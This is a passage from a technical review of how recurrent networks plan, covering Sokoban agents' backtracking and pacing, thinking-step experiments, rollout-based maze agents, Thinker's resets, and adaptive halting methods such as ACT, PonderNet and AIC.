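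As the negative value spreads back from the dead end, the squares nearer the target still receive positive activation from the target's side. How far the erasure spreads depends on which influence is stronger, and it may stop before the last junction. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the process as pruning the last few steps of a path and call it "a form of backtracking".

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows the negative value at D3 on the second tick of step 5, counting steps from zero. By the second tick of step 9, twelve ticks later, the channel shows the valid route.

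This sequence meets the definition of backtracking because the network had a path through D2 and D3, the path failed at a wall, and the network returned to D1 and took the other branch. But the maps of the retreat show only one long-term box-right channel. The winning activation at D1 was in box-down, and the competition there takes place among short-term channels. Square-by-square maps of the short-term channels at D1 on each of the twelve ticks would show this competition directly.

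### What happens without the negative value

To test whether the negative value causes the backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the value at D3 with its absolute value, which turned a strong negative into an equally strong positive. The edited network did not backtrack. On the second tick of step 9, when the unedited network had found the valid route, the edited one showed a path through the wall.

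Probe studies of revision lacked this kind of intervention, but the edit both removes the signal that erases the path and adds a positive value that the kernels would normally receive from a path that continues. The added value could preserve the path even if the negative value were only part of the reason for its removal. Setting D3 to zero instead would separate the two effects. If the path still didn't retreat, the negative value would be necessary, and if it did, some other process would have to be involved.

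Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the intervention on 512 levels. They selected cases in which a path activation dropped after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative, and forced the negative activation to be positive. This blocked the removal in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term channels.

The difference fits the rest of the mechanism. Short-term channels also inhibit one another, so a losing direction can disappear even when its neighbour along the path stays positive. Completed moves must also leave these channels. These causes may explain many of the short-term removals that the edit did not block, but we can't tell from the percentages how many.

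Neither figure measures how often the network backtracks. The sample includes only cases with a negative neighbour before the drop, so it leaves out removals with other causes and all the plans that the network never revised. A drop on one square also may not be part of a retreat to a junction. To estimate how often the network backtracks, one would take all lasting removals on ordinary levels, exclude completed moves, and count how many of the rest began at an obstacle and ended at a junction where another path replaced the first.

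### When the board is too large

The network trained on 10×10 boards, counting the outer wall. Its convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the final layer, which chooses the move, needs a fixed board size. For larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with a linear readout from their 2024 study. The readout has 135 parameters and predicts the network's next action with 77.9 per cent accuracy.

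With this readout, the network solves the backtrack level at 20×20 but fails on the 30×30 and 40×40 versions. It also fails on a zig-zag level on boards larger than 15×15. Maps of the 40×40 level show that path activations fade with distance, so the plan cannot extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The segments from the box and the target fade before they meet.

A path that is too long can also disappear without being rejected. An observer would see it form and then vanish, as in backtracking, although it had not reached a wall. The order in which the path disappears can help to tell the two apart. In backtracking, the loss begins where the path met an obstacle and moves back towards a junction, while a path that is too long weakens along its length.

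Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by a constant, which they call weight steering. The ICLR paper is inconsistent about the constant. According to the main text, a factor of 1.4 solves the 40×40 backtrack level. According to the appendix, 1.2 solves it, along with zig-zag levels up to 25×25. The appendix also shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop on the 40×40 board, while activations elsewhere change chaotically. The appendix is more specific and includes a map of the failure, so 1.2 is probably correct.

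An example with invented numbers shows why such a small difference could matter. Suppose a path keeps 85 per cent of its strength from each square to the next. It has about 9 per cent left after 15 squares and almost nothing after 40. Multiplying 0.85 by 1.2 gives 1.02, so the path roughly holds its strength. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.19, so every path, including the wrong ones, grows until the gates saturate. A negative value at a wall then has to overcome much stronger support from the rest of the path. This is only an analogy, because the real network has many channels and nonlinear gates, but it fits what happened. The weights have to carry a plan across the board without making it too strong for the network to abandon.

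### When the longer path wins

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that path activations record the plan and also act like a value function, which in search estimates how good a state or plan is. In their account, negative values mark a bad path and spread along it, and when paths compete, the network keeps the one with the strongest activation. If this is right, the network drops a path because it has assigned that path a low value.

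One of their experiments shows how limited this value is. They chose a level with a shorter route on the right and a longer one on the left, and edited the network's starting state so that both paths were already partly built, each two squares short of the target. Both paths reached the target, but the left one arrived with higher activation, and the network kept it and pruned the shorter one. When they started the left path three squares away and kept the right path at two, the network kept the right path.

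Because of the step penalty, a value function that matched the training reward would favour the shorter route in both versions. In the path channels, the choice depends on which path connects first and how strong it is when it connects, rather than on a record of length. On an ordinary level both paths start from nothing and grow at similar speeds, so the shorter one usually connects first. The network therefore tends to choose short routes without comparing their lengths.

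The network can therefore drop a path that has not failed and is no worse than its rival. The negative value from a wall reflects failure, but winner-takes-all inhibition responds only to the strength of activations, regardless of their cause. The 2025 title claimed a value function, but Taufeeque and colleagues call it "sort of a value function" in their slides, and the abstract of the ICLR version does not mention one. The more cautious wording suits the experiment better.

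### Training and other seeds

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at saved copies of the network from different points in training to see when the winner-takes-all weights appeared. They measured the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves, *self*, and to those of other directions, *cross*, and combined them as

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The result is +1 when each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others, and −1 when the pattern is reversed. It was about −1 early in training and reached +1 at around 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the two billion steps in the full training run.

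The change looks sudden partly because the formula gives +1 when *self* is 0.01 and *cross* is −0.01, just as it does for the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. The measure therefore shows when the weights acquired the right signs, not when they became strong enough to settle a competition, and they kept growing in size long afterwards. It also does not show when the network first erased a path from a wall, because it leaves out the kernels that carry negative values. Testing the backtrack level on the same saved copies would show when that happened.

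To check whether the mechanism was specific to one network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same architecture from four other random seeds. They labelled channels automatically by how well each predicted future movements. On the original network, this method recovered the hand-labelled box and player channels with an F1 of 73.7 out of 100, so its counts are approximate. It found 21 to 28 box channels in each new network, and both short-term and long-term channels in all four. Every network had straight extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern.

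The replication across seeds supports the parts of the mechanism that build a plan and choose between directions more strongly than it supports backtracking. It covered path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all weights, but not the interventions on negative values at walls. The same kernels could carry an erasing signal in the other networks, but that depends on how strong the negative contributions at obstacles are relative to the support for the path. All five networks also have the same architecture and play the same game.

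### Compared with depth-first search

On the backtrack level, a depth-first search from the target would use its stored list of squares to return from D3 to D1, and its record of visited squares to avoid the same dead end. The Sokoban network backtracks without a stored list. The path exists only as values on the squares it crosses, and nearby squares and a summary of the whole board affect each square. Two directions compete at D1. The turn kernel has already activated the other direction there, so it can grow when the path through D2 weakens and the inhibition eases. The network may not need a record of visited squares either. The wall at D3 stays in the input image, so its negative contribution returns at every tick and should keep the failed path from growing back.

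The network also develops several paths at once. While one path retreats, others can grow from the box, the target and the other boxes. An experimenter therefore has to follow each path separately, unlike in a depth-first search, which has only one path to measure. Counting all active squares together would hide a retreat if another path grew by the same amount.

This mechanism also differs from dead-end filling, because on the backtrack level the failed path was part of the plan before the network removed it. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the forerunner of this research, reports dead-end filling in a maze network.

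The network differs from a depth-first Sokoban solver most importantly in what counts as failure. The solver moves between positions of the whole board, so it can reject a push that traps another box. The network plans for each box separately, and the backtracking that Taufeeque and colleagues traced begins when a path meets a wall. In most of the revisions that Bush and colleagues pictured, the short route crossed open floor, so the wall mechanism alone does not explain them. Taufeeque and colleagues also found cases that their account cannot explain, in which moving the player by one square changed the network's route, even though the change did not match the best plan.

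## When the Sokoban agent stops planning and starts to push

The mechanisms described so far let a Sokoban network drop a path, but they don't end its planning as a whole. Unlike some agents, a DRC has no output trained to halt its computation, so researchers must infer from its behaviour when it has planned enough. The best evidence is the first push that the agent cannot undo. The network keeps computing after that push and may still revise the routes of other boxes, but the agent can no longer change its plan safely.

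### What extra time changes

To test whether the agent starts too soon, Guez and colleagues made trained agents take up to ten no-ops, actions with no effect, at the start of each episode. Across five DRC networks tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, the extra computation raised the solve rate by about 5 per cent. A fully connected LSTM, which lacks the DRC's grid-shaped memory, did not improve. The DRC agents had therefore been acting while more computation could still help. Bush and colleagues studied a separately trained agent, which also solved more medium and hard levels when given thinking steps.

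In their replication, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps let the agent solve an extra 4.7 per cent of medium levels. Longer waits added nothing, and the solve rate fell slightly at around 16 steps. The agent solved 6.87 per cent of levels only with the six steps, and 2.23 per cent only without them. On levels that it solved both times, the six steps raised its return in 18.98 per cent of all levels and lowered it in 5.26 per cent. Including levels that it failed both times but with a lower return after waiting, waiting did harm on about 9 per cent of levels, so a good stopping rule would have to distinguish between levels.

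Much of the benefit came from avoiding greedy pushes. In the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none, the agent without thinking steps placed its first box about four steps too early. In one such level, it began by pushing one box a square to the right and later blocked a second box while moving a third. With thinking steps, it put the third box away first and solved the level. Waiting prevents bad pushes in the first few moves, but that cannot fully explain the benefit, because even without waiting the agent took more than six steps on average to place its first box.

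Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, but the number of positions that A* expands poorly predicted how many steps a level needed. The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

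On larger boards, the number of thinking steps that worked varied widely between levels. The agent solved one level only with 128 thinking steps. It solved another with anything from 0 to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. If the agent's plan only improved with each tick, extra thinking would not make it fail a level it could already solve.

### Walking in circles

When it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes returns to an earlier position without having moved a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. In one of their case studies, the agent walks up and down the same stretch of floor several times before it starts pushing boxes. When given six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box.

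Most cycles start early. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority must start much later.

Under this network's training rewards, each step of pacing incurs a penalty of 0.1 and, because the discount rate is 0.97, reduces the present value of every later reward by 3 per cent. Suppose an agent would finish a level in 30 steps with a probability of 0.77 (roughly this network's solve rate on medium levels) and would otherwise walk about until the time limit. If we ignore the rewards for individual boxes, a two-step cycle increases the agent's expected return only if it raises that probability by at least about 5 percentage points. Six steps of delay would have to raise it by about 16 points, far more than the 4.7 that six thinking steps achieve on average. Pacing on every level would therefore lose reward, but pacing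 only on the levels where it helps could gain some.

Alternatively, pacing may just be a wasteful habit that training failed to remove. Taufeeque and colleagues argue against this because their ResNet almost never goes in cycles after the same amount of training. But a ResNet has no memory, so when it returns to a position it faces the same choice again and may never get out. Training therefore penalizes its cycles much more heavily than the DRC's. The ResNet shows that training can remove disastrous cycles, but this is little evidence that training would also remove mildly harmful ones.

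Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it moves in cycles until time runs out, after 120 steps in these tests. These cycles don't prepare a plan, so counting them would overstate how long the agent plans. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore exclude cycles that come after the agent places its last box. This filter is rough, because an agent can get one box permanently stuck early and still place others, and any cycles in between are still counted. A solver such as A* could filter more accurately by checking whether the position at the start of each cycle still has a solution.

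### The plan when a cycle starts

If the agent paces because it hasn't finished planning, its plan should be worse when a cycle starts than at the same point in other levels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels, merging those that overlapped. They used their box-directions probe to compare the agent's plans in these cycles with its plans at steps from levels where it was not in a cycle, sampled with the same distribution of times.

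| Measure | Cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan F1 at the start | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The 17-point gap at the start is the most informative result. The two groups are matched for time, so a habit of delaying for the first few steps of every level would not produce the gap. Pacing also does not move the boxes, so it does not itself change the box moves that the probe has to predict. However, the two groups come from different levels, and difficulty could affect both the plan and the pacing. The distributions also overlap, so many cycles could be accidental.

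The plan improves faster during cycles mostly because it starts out worse, so the faster gain is little further evidence that the agent uses the time to plan. During cycles, the plan starts with an F1 of 51.13 per cent, which is 48.87 points short of perfect, and a gain of 0.96 points closes about 2 per cent of that gap. Outside cycles, a gain of 0.60 points closes about 2 per cent of a 31.87-point gap. The network seems to improve its plan at about the same relative rate whether or not the agent is pacing. A separate measurement on medium levels gave gains of 1.40 points during cycles and 0.84 outside them, a similar ratio.

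The difference in growth has a similar problem. An agent pushing boxes uses up its plan, because completed pushes are no longer future moves. A pacing agent completes no pushes, so its plan would show more net growth even if both agents added squares to their plans at the same speed. Testing whether the network plans differently during a cycle would require matching steps by current plan quality as well as by time, and leaving out steps on which a box moves.

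### Replacing the walk with a wait

These comparisons are correlational, so Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened by giving the agent six thinking steps at the start. This removed about 75 per cent of the cycles in the first five steps. In a DRC(1,1), thinking steps removed about 60 per cent, from which they infer that the smaller network makes more accidental cycles. But a thinking step gives a DRC(1,1) one tick instead of three, so the smaller network may only have needed more thinking steps.

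In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the agent just before it began a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed the same path it had taken after the original cycle for at least 30 moves. Thirty moves is also the median length of a full solution on the unfiltered training levels. In these cases, the agent gained nothing from the walking itself, such as a better position or a different view of the board.

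Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Pacing Outside the Box* that 82.39 per cent of cycles disappeared after this substitution, and take this as confirmation that the network uses cycles to form a plan. The figure is the share of cases in which no cycle began in the N steps after the wait. A new cycle began in the other 17.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent after a real cycle, so waiting was a good but imperfect substitute for walking. Part of this difference comes from the way they counted. They merged overlapping cycles, so a long spell of walking to and fro counts as a single cycle, and a period without cycles is more likely to follow it.

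Both experiments show that the agent can do without the walking, but not that it walks in order to think. The substitution gives the network exactly as many ticks as it had when it left the original cycle, so any explanation in which its behaviour depends on elapsed ticks, including a simple internal clock, predicts the same moves afterwards. Varying the length of the wait would be more informative. If the agent is finishing a plan, it should still pace for a while after a wait shorter than the cycle, and the number of ticks it needs should vary with the level.

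### Training with a no-op

Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with a no-op action and varied the penalty for using it. When the no-op had a smaller penalty than walking, no-ops replaced cycles, but the combined number of steps spent on cycles and no-ops stayed roughly constant.

This is the best evidence that the agent paces to gain time to compute. If cycles were accidents of navigation, we would not expect a low-penalty no-op to reduce their number. The roughly constant total suggests that the agent needs a certain amount of computation and gets it with the smallest penalty available. But the solve rate in this experiment fell from 70 to 60 per cent, so the networks differed in skill as well as in how they waited, and a weaker network might need a different amount of time.

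When a network with a no-op outputs that action, its activations must contain a signal that favours waiting over moving, because the output depends on them. Training the network to choose between waiting and moving encourages this signal to develop. The original network could choose only among four moves, and it might pace without having such a signal.

### The search for a "not ready" signal

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a Pacing probe to predict from the whole board's activations whether the original agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31.0 per cent. A probe that always predicted a cycle would score 12.8 per cent, which implies that the agent was in a cycle on about 7 per cent of the steps tested. The researchers conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

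That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The training data left out the first five steps of each episode, when more than half of all cycles start, so the probe learned mostly from later cycles, which may have different causes. Its label was also unsuitable for finding a readiness signal, because an unready agent could walk in a straight line and a ready one could cross its own path by accident. And a linear probe could miss a signal that depends on how two routes compare.

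Another possible trigger for pushing is the critic's estimate of future reward. The agent might, for example, start to push when this estimate passes some level. A Value probe trained on the whole board explained between 97.7 and 99.7 per cent of the variance in the estimate, depending on the layer, while one trained on single squares explained between 41.0 and 79.2 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that the single-square probe was detecting the values of different plans but found none.

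They suspect that the critic counts the squares the agent will step on, and in their 2025 study Taufeeque and colleagues similarly suggest that it counts active squares in the path channels. Such a count would be a poor measure of whether a plan is ready. Each step reduces the total reward, so a longer route has a lower value, and a half-built plan has fewer active squares than the finished one. Unless the critic corrects for missing pieces, it would overrate an incomplete plan and lower its estimate as the plan grew. The network also doesn't choose moves by reading the critic's output, because the policy and the value estimate come from separate final layers. Both could still use the same information, since averages over the whole board were enough to recover most of the value estimate, and the network feeds such averages back into every square.

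No one has found a readable "not ready" signal in this network, but neither of the two probes tested for one directly. A better probe would predict whether the current plan would solve the level if carried out unchanged, and its training data would include the opening steps.

### Waiting, delaying or dithering

The agent may pace because some part of the network detects that the plan is incomplete and delays pushing. Taufeeque and colleagues lean towards this explanation in their slides, where they describe the agent as "waiting for the eureka moment". Training may instead have taught the agent to delay for a few steps at the start of a level, whatever its plan. Or the agent may have no disposition to wait, and turn round only because the plan that selects its moves keeps changing.

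A fixed delay is the least likely of these to be the main cause. It doesn't explain why some cycles start late, or why plans are worse when cycles start than at the same steps in other levels. It would also reduce the agent's reward on easy levels, which make up most of its training. It could still account for some of the early cycles, because thinking steps would use up the delay just as they would let the agent complete a plan.

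The third explanation relies only on known parts of the network. Eight channels pick out the next move. Four mark it at the player's square, and editing them changed the agent's move in 98.9 per cent of cases. The other four spread it over the board, and editing them changed the move in 99.7 per cent. In the path channels that feed these eight, competing routes can stay active for several ticks. If the leading route changes while the player is walking, the player turns round. This explanation doesn't require a separate brake, though some of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret might contain one.

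One artificial level shows this. A single box stands next to a target, and the player can reach it equally well from the left or the right. The agent takes three steps to the right, comes back and then goes left. The puzzle is almost trivial, so the agent can hardly need six steps of extra computation. When Taufeeque and colleagues broke the tie by using a probe to strengthen one route on the first step, the agent followed that route without cycling first.

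The same instability can involve boxes. In one training level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, puts another box there and repeats this indefinitely, because its plan sends both boxes to the same place. Such cases are rare, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, but they show that the agent can fail to settle on a plan even when it loses reward with each change.

An unsettled plan doesn't explain the whole pattern, however. If the agent simply followed whichever route was ahead, some of its early changes of direction should include pushes, and many of those would make the level unsolvable. The pacing data can't be used to measure how often this happens, because a cycle counts as pacing only if no box moves. One could instead measure how often the agent takes an available push on steps where its plan is about to change. If it pushes less often than its leading route implies,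 something is suppressing pushes. If it pushes just as often, the same indecision produces both the harmless pacing and the harmful greedy pushes that thinking steps prevent.

Interventions could separate the explanations more directly. Thinking steps advance both the plan and any internal clock, so an experimenter would need to change one without the other. They could do this by copying a completed plan into the path channels at the first step and leaving the rest of the memory alone. An agent with a fixed delay should still pace, while an agent that was waiting for a plan or undecided between plans should begin to push.

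To distinguish waiting from dithering, an experimenter could make one direction win at the player's square while the rest of the plan is still incomplete. An agent that waits for a readiness signal should still not push, whereas one that was only dithering should. The opposite test would take a complete plan with two equally good routes and cut the inhibition between them. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in 2025 and reported that both routes stayed active, but not whether the player then walked back and forth. A dithering agent should do so even though its plan is complete.

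The two may also be related. Walking back and forth while the plan is weak gives the network more ticks, and on difficult levels those ticks can prevent a push that makes the level unsolvable. Training could therefore have preserved an instability that happened to be useful, without producing a representation of being unready. This would fit both the Pacing probe's weak result and the retrained networks' switch to no-ops once waiting was penalized less than walking.

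## Agents trained to decide when to simulate, restart or act

Researchers have to infer from a DRC agent's pacing whether it has finished planning, but other agents output that decision directly. Depending on the design, they can choose to simulate, restart a simulation or act, and a log of their outputs records each choice. Whether a choice was good depends on what further thinking would have gained, which the log doesn't show.

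### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected gain in return from one more step of thinking, minus the return lost by taking that step. An agent that maximises its return should keep thinking as long as the expected gain exceeds the loss.

Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, apply this idea to an agent that can process the same observation several times before it acts. Let W_d(s) be the expected return from acting in state s after d steps of processing, with the agent's later behaviour held fixed, and let c be the cost of a step. The best depth is the one that maximises

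W_d(s) − c·d

A simple rule for choosing the depth is to stop as soon as the next step would gain less than c, the penalty per step. This finds the best depth if the gains never grow from one step to the next, because once a step gains less than c, every later step will too. When gains can grow, the rule may stop too early. Suppose that c is 0.05 and that acting after one, two or three steps would return 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80. The second step gains nothing, so the rule stops after one step, with 0.45 after the penalty, although three steps would have given 0.65. The agent should instead continue whenever some number of further steps would together gain more than their total penalty.

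The long-corridor Sokoban levels that Bush and colleagues built are probably of this kind. On the longest corridors, the first thinking step would often have looked useless if judged by the agent's next move, because the backward chain of arrows had not yet reached the entrance.

Real agents don't know W_d(s) in advance, so they have to learn from experience to recognise the situations where more thought helps.

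### An agent that can simulate before it moves

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to navigate small mazes. Each maze is a 4×4 grid whose edges wrap round, so an agent that leaves on the left reappears on the right. The agent explores until it finds a hidden goal. It is then moved to a random square and must return to the goal as often as it can within 20 seconds of game time. The walls and goal change every episode while the trained weights stay fixed, so the agent can adapt to a new maze only through its activations.

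At each step, the network chooses one of four moves or a "rollout", a simulated walk. In a rollout, the agent repeatedly samples a move from its own policy and uses a learned world model to predict where the move leads. The rollout ends when it reaches the goal or after eight moves. The network then receives the list of simulated moves and a flag for whether they reached the goal, and chooses its next action with the agent still on the same square.

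A move takes 400 milliseconds of game time and a rollout takes 120, or 0.3 of a move. A rollout therefore saves time if it shortens the remaining route by more than 0.3 moves on average.

After training, about 30 per cent of the agent's choices were rollouts, and it chose them more often early in a trial and far from the goal. Jensen and colleagues forced the agent to perform a set number of rollouts just after it first found the goal, then blocked any more until it returned there. The agent needed fewer moves to return as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. When they ran the network for the same number of updates but set the rollout results to zero, the improvement was much smaller. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the content of the simulations rather than the extra running time. Thinking steps in a DRC don't allow this comparison because they provide only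 extra running time.

The agent also collected less reward when Jensen and colleagues prevented rollouts, and when they kept the number of rollouts the same but randomized their timing. The second result shows that the agent's timing is better than chance, but an agent that always simulates when it lands on a new square would probably beat random timing too. Comparing the two agents would show whether the original agent's timing depends on more than whether the square is new.

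Two other observations fit the value of computation. Networks of every size simulated less as their unaided choices improved during training, and smaller networks often simulated more than larger ones. Both patterns are expected if the agent simulates when its first choice is unreliable. Jensen and colleagues also had 94 people play the game and found that they tended to think longer in situations where the agent was more likely to simulate. The correlation was 0.19, but it fell to 0.07 after they controlled for distance from the goal. Most of the correlation therefore arises because both people and the agent think more when the goal is far away.

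### What a failed simulation changes

The most useful experiment for studying revision tests how a rollout's success or failure affects the agent's next move. Jensen and colleagues stopped the agent after it had found the goal and drew rollouts from the same maze, square and hidden state until they had one that reached the goal and one that didn't. The probability that the agent would take the first simulated move rose after a successful rollout and fell after a failed one.

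Both rollouts started from an identical network, so earlier differences between a good and a bad run can't explain the result. No Sokoban study has a control this clean for the arrows that shift away from a blocked route. But the two rollouts differ in their moves as well as their outcome, and the network receives both. Flipping the outcome flag while keeping the simulated moves the same would show how much of the change depends on the reported outcome.

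The agent was also less likely to simulate again after a successful rollout than after a failed one, so it had learned a tendency to stop planning once it found a route that worked.

This is revision in response to failure, but the agent can't backtrack. Jensen and colleagues designed it so that it can't end a rollout early at a dead end, and every rollout starts from the agent's current square. A rollout can also fail without meeting a dead end, by wandering for eight moves. It's also unclear whether the agent compares routes. Jensen and colleagues expect that each rollout slightly improves a single policy and that the agent doesn't store several routes and choose among them, but they didn't test how many rollouts it can remember.

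Recordings from three rats in a changing maze showed a similar pattern. While a rat stands still, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in the order in which they would fire along a path, which neuroscientists call replay. When a replay reached the goal without crossing a wall, the rat's next move matched the first replayed step 62 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for other replays. This doesn't establish that replays influence the next move, because a rat that was already about to go the right way might produce both the replay and the move. Researchers can't test this by returning the rat to the same mental state and drawing a second replay.

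### An agent that can abandon a simulation

Jensen and colleagues' agent decides how many routes to simulate but must finish each one it starts. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) trains a Sokoban agent that can abandon a route partway but doesn't control how much it simulates in total. The agent picks each simulated move and, with it, decides whether to reset the simulation to the real board. A learned world model predicts the result of the move, the reward and the future return. The agent also receives a running summary of its simulations, which includes how often it has tried each possible next move and the average and best returns that followed.

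A Thinker agent always takes 19 simulated steps before each real one, whether the position is trivial or difficult, and a simulation resets automatically when it reaches a depth of five. Chung and colleagues list the fixed amount of planning among the limitations of their method. Simulated steps earn no reward and carry no penalty, and the discount rate is adjusted so that these steps don't reduce the value of later rewards. Because the agent never decides when to stop planning, its behaviour can't show whether an agent has learned when to stop.

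The agent has to decide how to use its 19 steps. If it never reset early, it would simulate three routes of five moves and one of four. Resetting early lets it leave a hopeless route and use the remaining steps on a better one, which is useful even though there is no penalty for thinking overall.

Chung and colleagues examined the resets over 20,000 real decisions. They scored each simulated route by adding its predicted rewards to the estimated value of the position it had reached, then subtracting the estimated value of the real position. Routes that the agent reset tended to score lower than routes it continued. When a route had gone badly wrong, such as by pushing a box where it could never be recovered, the agent was very likely to reset.

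Monte Carlo tree search, the hand-written method in MuZero, returns to the start each time it reaches a position it has not explored before, however promising that position is. The Thinker agent instead learned to drop bad routes and usually kept extending a promising one through several new positions. It went much deeper when Chung and colleagues raised the depth limit to ten.

These resets are much easier to interpret than disappearing arrows because the failed route is in the log, the evaluation is a number the agent received, and the reset is an output. The evidence that low scores cause resets is still correlational, since a low score coincides with other signs of trouble that the agent can detect in the world model's activations. An experimenter could test this by lowering the predicted value of a good position, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the agent resets.

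A reset also goes back further than a backtracking step. In the small maze described earlier, a depth-first search returns from the dead end only to junction J, whereas a Thinker agent has to return to S and simulate the step to J again. The agent would in effect be backtracking if it then repeated the failed route up to the last point with an untried option and took that option. Counting the opening moves that each new simulation shares with the previous one would show whether the agent does this.

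When the agent moved, it most often took the move whose best simulated return was highest. It therefore generates several partial plans, evaluates them and tends to select the best, which comes close to the strict definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues use. But the designers supplied much of that procedure, namely the reset, the summary and the value estimates. When they removed the value estimates and the suggested moves that accompany them, the agent failed to learn. It also needed either the summary or a memory, but not both.

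The agent solved 94.5 per cent of levels within 50 million frames of training, compared with 56.7 per cent for the same learning algorithm without a world model. Performance fell substantially when Chung and colleagues replaced the simulated moves with random ones, which shows that the agent's learned choice of moves to simulate matters. Monte Carlo tree search with the same world model needed 1,280 simulations per move to match what the agent achieved with 19 steps.

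### Halting probabilities

Networks that learn when to stop computing predate both of these agents. Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) in 2016. As Salla and Stepputtis describe it, ACT adds a halting unit to a recurrent network and trains it on the task error plus a penalty for each step, called the "ponder cost". PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell published in 2021, gives the network a probability of stopping at each step. Its training minimises the expected error and pulls the stopping times towards a geometric distribution, which is what a constant chance of stopping would produce. Both methods learn from prediction tasks, in which stopping early affects a single answer, whereas stopping early can change an agent's action and therefore every situation it meets afterwards.

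Salla and Stepputtis's method, Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC), treats the decision to stop and the action as one choice. An encoder turns the observation into a vector z₀. A single block of weights then refines the vector up to eight times, with z_d = z_{d−1} + F(z_{d−1}). After each refinement, the network outputs a distribution over actions π_d, a predicted return and a halting probability h_d. It receives no new observations and simulates no moves during refinement. Researchers can therefore use AIC to study when an agent stops thinking, but not how it abandons a route, because AIC produces no routes.

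The halting probability h_d is conditional. It is the chance of stopping at depth d for an agent that has got that far. The chance of getting that far is

S_d = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_{d−1})

with S₁ = 1. If D is the maximum depth, the probability that the agent stops at depth d in state s is

q(d | s) = S_d · h_d for d < D, and q(D | s) = S_D

because an agent that reaches the maximum has to stop. The joint distribution over depth and action is then

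p(a, d | s) = q(d | s) · π_d(a | s)

Salla and Stepputtis give an example with a maximum depth of four and halting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25 at depths one, two and three. The agent stops at depth one with probability 0.2 and at depth two with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It stops at depth three with probability 0.08 and reaches the maximum with probability 0.24. If the agent chooses a certain action with probability 0.7 after stopping at depth two, the joint probability of that depth and action is 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.336.

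Training works on this joint probability. When a decision turns out better than expected, the learning algorithm makes the action more likely, together with the choice to stop there and the earlier choices to continue. When it turns out worse, the algorithm makes all of them less likely. Nobody has to label the right depth for any state. To stop the agent from always thinking for as long as it can, the training loss includes a depth penalty,

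λ · (1/D) · Σ d · q(d | s)

which is the expected depth as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by a weight λ. In the example the expected depth is 2.36, so the penalty is 0.59λ. Each step has a price of λ/D.

During training, the agent stops at random according to these probabilities, but in testing it stops at the first depth where h_d exceeds 0.5. The agent in the example would always stop at depth two in testing, which would differ from its average depth in training.

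The halting output doesn't use the return predictions made at successive depths, and replacing those predictions in a trained network doesn't change when it stops. Salla and Stepputtis use the difference between the predictions as a diagnostic, and it appears to measure the value of computation directly. But even if this predicted gain shrinks just before the agent stops, we can't conclude that the agent stopped because of it.

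### What a fixed schedule gives up

Salla and Stepputtis prove a lower bound on what an agent loses if it ignores the state when deciding how long to plan. They assume that a fraction ε of states are hard and the rest are easy. The agent can get the best return after one step in an easy state but needs K steps in a hard one. Stopping at an earlier depth d in a hard state loses at least Δ(1 − d/K), where Δ sets the scale of the loss.

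An ideal agent spends one step on easy states and K on hard ones, so its expected depth is b = 1 + ε(K − 1), and it loses nothing. Theorem 1 states that any schedule blind to the state, with the same expected depth or less, loses on average at least

εΔ(1 − b/K)

A blind schedule gives hard states the same average depth as other states, at most b. The bound on the loss is linear in d, so the average loss on hard states is at least Δ(1 − b/K). Hard states make up a fraction ε of the total.

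With 10 per cent of states hard and K = 8, the ideal agent has an expected depth of 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.7. A blind schedule with the same expected depth loses at least 0.1 × (1 − 1.7/8) × Δ, or about 0.079Δ. Choosing depths at random doesn't lower this bound. If a schedule gives eight steps to a randomly chosen tenth of decisions and one step to the rest, its average depth is also 1.7, but nine out of ten hard states still get a single step. In the mildest case the theorem allows, its loss equals the bound. A schedule that always takes one step would lose 0.0875Δ in the same case, so raising the computation by 70 per cent without regard to the state reduces the loss by only a tenth.

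The theorem concerns an ideal agent that already knows which states are hard. Its conditions allow hard states in which nothing improves until the eighth step. In such a state, an agent following the simple rule of testing each step by its immediate gain would stop at depth one and miss the benefit. To do better than a fixed schedule, it would have to recognise a hard state from the outset. Nothing in the theorem suggests that training will produce this ability.

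### AIC against fixed depths

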